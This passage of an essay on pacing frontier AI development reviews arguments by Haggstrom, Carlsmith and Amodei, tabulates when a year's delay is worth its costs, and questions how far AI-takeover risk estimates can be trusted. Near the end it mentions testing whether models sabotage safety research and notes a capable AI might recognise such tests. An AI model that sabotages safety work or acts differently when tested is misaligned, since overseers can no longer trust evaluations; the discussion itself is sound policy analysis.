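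*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* accepts that safeguards solve most problems with current systems, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will make the risks of stronger AI acceptable. Haggstrom (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought the driver should stop, and had read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow down to 50 km/h. After Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, he revised the proposed speed to 85 km/h. He assumes, optimistically, that there will be six more generations of Anthropic's models once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days.

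### When restraint does harm

Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) argues for restraint without relying on a particular risk estimate. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks for himself.) He argues that safety work takes time, even if AI does most of it, and that disaster follows if humanity has too little time to make each new generation of AI safe before it arrives. People who accept that this could realistically happen but refuse to slow down have, in his words, a plan "to die" in those cases. He therefore thinks the world should at least be able to stop AI development, which he calls building the brakes. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can support this too, because the ability to stop is useful even if it will probably not be needed.

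He is less sure that restraint will work in practice. Governments can count chips, but monitoring research on methods is much harder. As methods improve, any chips that escape control become more dangerous, which limits how long an agreement can last. Ordering a halt is also easier than deciding when work may resume. An international body that approved each new step would probably have to see how the systems work, and companies and governments would hesitate to share their secrets.

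Carlsmith worries most about the power that such a body might gain. Many forms of international restraint concentrate AI development among fewer actors, and others could give authoritarian states an advantage. Like Bostrom, he also worries about political backlash and overhang.

The risk estimates include none of these harms, and how much the harms matter depends on the starting risk. The table assumes that a year's delay removes 47% of the risk, the figure in the project's example, whatever the starting risk. The last column gives the largest share of everything at stake that the delay could destroy, including through deaths and political harm, before racing became the better choice.

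| Risk at full speed | Risk after a year's delay | Largest loss that leaves the delay worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 58% |
| 25% | 13% | 13% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With a starting risk of 5%, the deaths of 2.5% of people in a year would cancel the gain from the delay. At 10%, the delay is still worthwhile despite those deaths, but not if it also brings a 5% chance of lasting tyranny as bad as extinction. At 75%, neither harm comes close to outweighing the gain. On the impersonal standard, the calculation excludes ordinary deaths but still counts tyranny.

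A constant 47% is doubtful at both ends of the table. People who put the risk at 1% may think developers will solve the remaining problems anyway, in which case a delay adds little. People who put the risk very high may think a year is far too short. The forum commenter who wanted to punish the spread of AI knowledge put the risk of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the leading laboratories carry on, and valued delay mainly because it leaves time for a miracle.

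### How far to trust the numbers

All of these risk figures are judgements. Nobody has seen a takeoff, so forecasters cannot count how often takeoffs end in disaster or compare fast ones with slow ones. Engineers also have no track record for the first reactor of a new type, but they can test its parts and calculate from known physics. No accepted theory connects a month of alignment research to a change in the chance of AI takeover.

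The estimates are also less independent than they look. Greenblatt's Plan E and the AI Futures Project's full-speed example both have a risk of 75%, but Greenblatt and the project belong to the same small field and use similar lettered plans, so they have probably influenced each other. Gan's calculations use the project's 75% and 40% as inputs, so they cannot confirm those figures. People who think AI takeover is unlikely seldom make a career of studying it, which probably raises the average estimate among specialists.

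Averaging such estimates does not help much. Averaging five people's estimates reduces the variance of the error by 80% if their errors are independent, but by only 16% if the correlation between their errors is 0.8.

Amodei's judgement has a different weakness, which is that he runs a company that profits from continued AI development. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic was preparing for a public share offering when he published the September essay. He may still be right, and calling for any slowdown goes partly against his financial interest. But an outsider has reason to give less weight to his confidence that a moderate delay is enough.

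The survey medians of 5% and 10% that Jones cites come from a wider group, but they estimate overall risk, without separate figures for fast and slow development. An independent panel would have to estimate both, for instance the risk of an 18-month takeoff and of one that regulators had stretched to 30 months. To avoid the selection problem, the forecasters should assume the same governments and companies in both cases. They should also say how much of the difference comes from time and how much from better safety work.

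Nobody could score the panel's answers directly, because at most one of the two futures will happen, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to score them. The panel could instead forecast nearer-term results, such as how often a new model will try to sabotage safety research in tests after three or nine more months of alignment work. If those forecasts proved accurate, the panel's views on longer delays would deserve more trust, although a more capable AI might recognise such tests.
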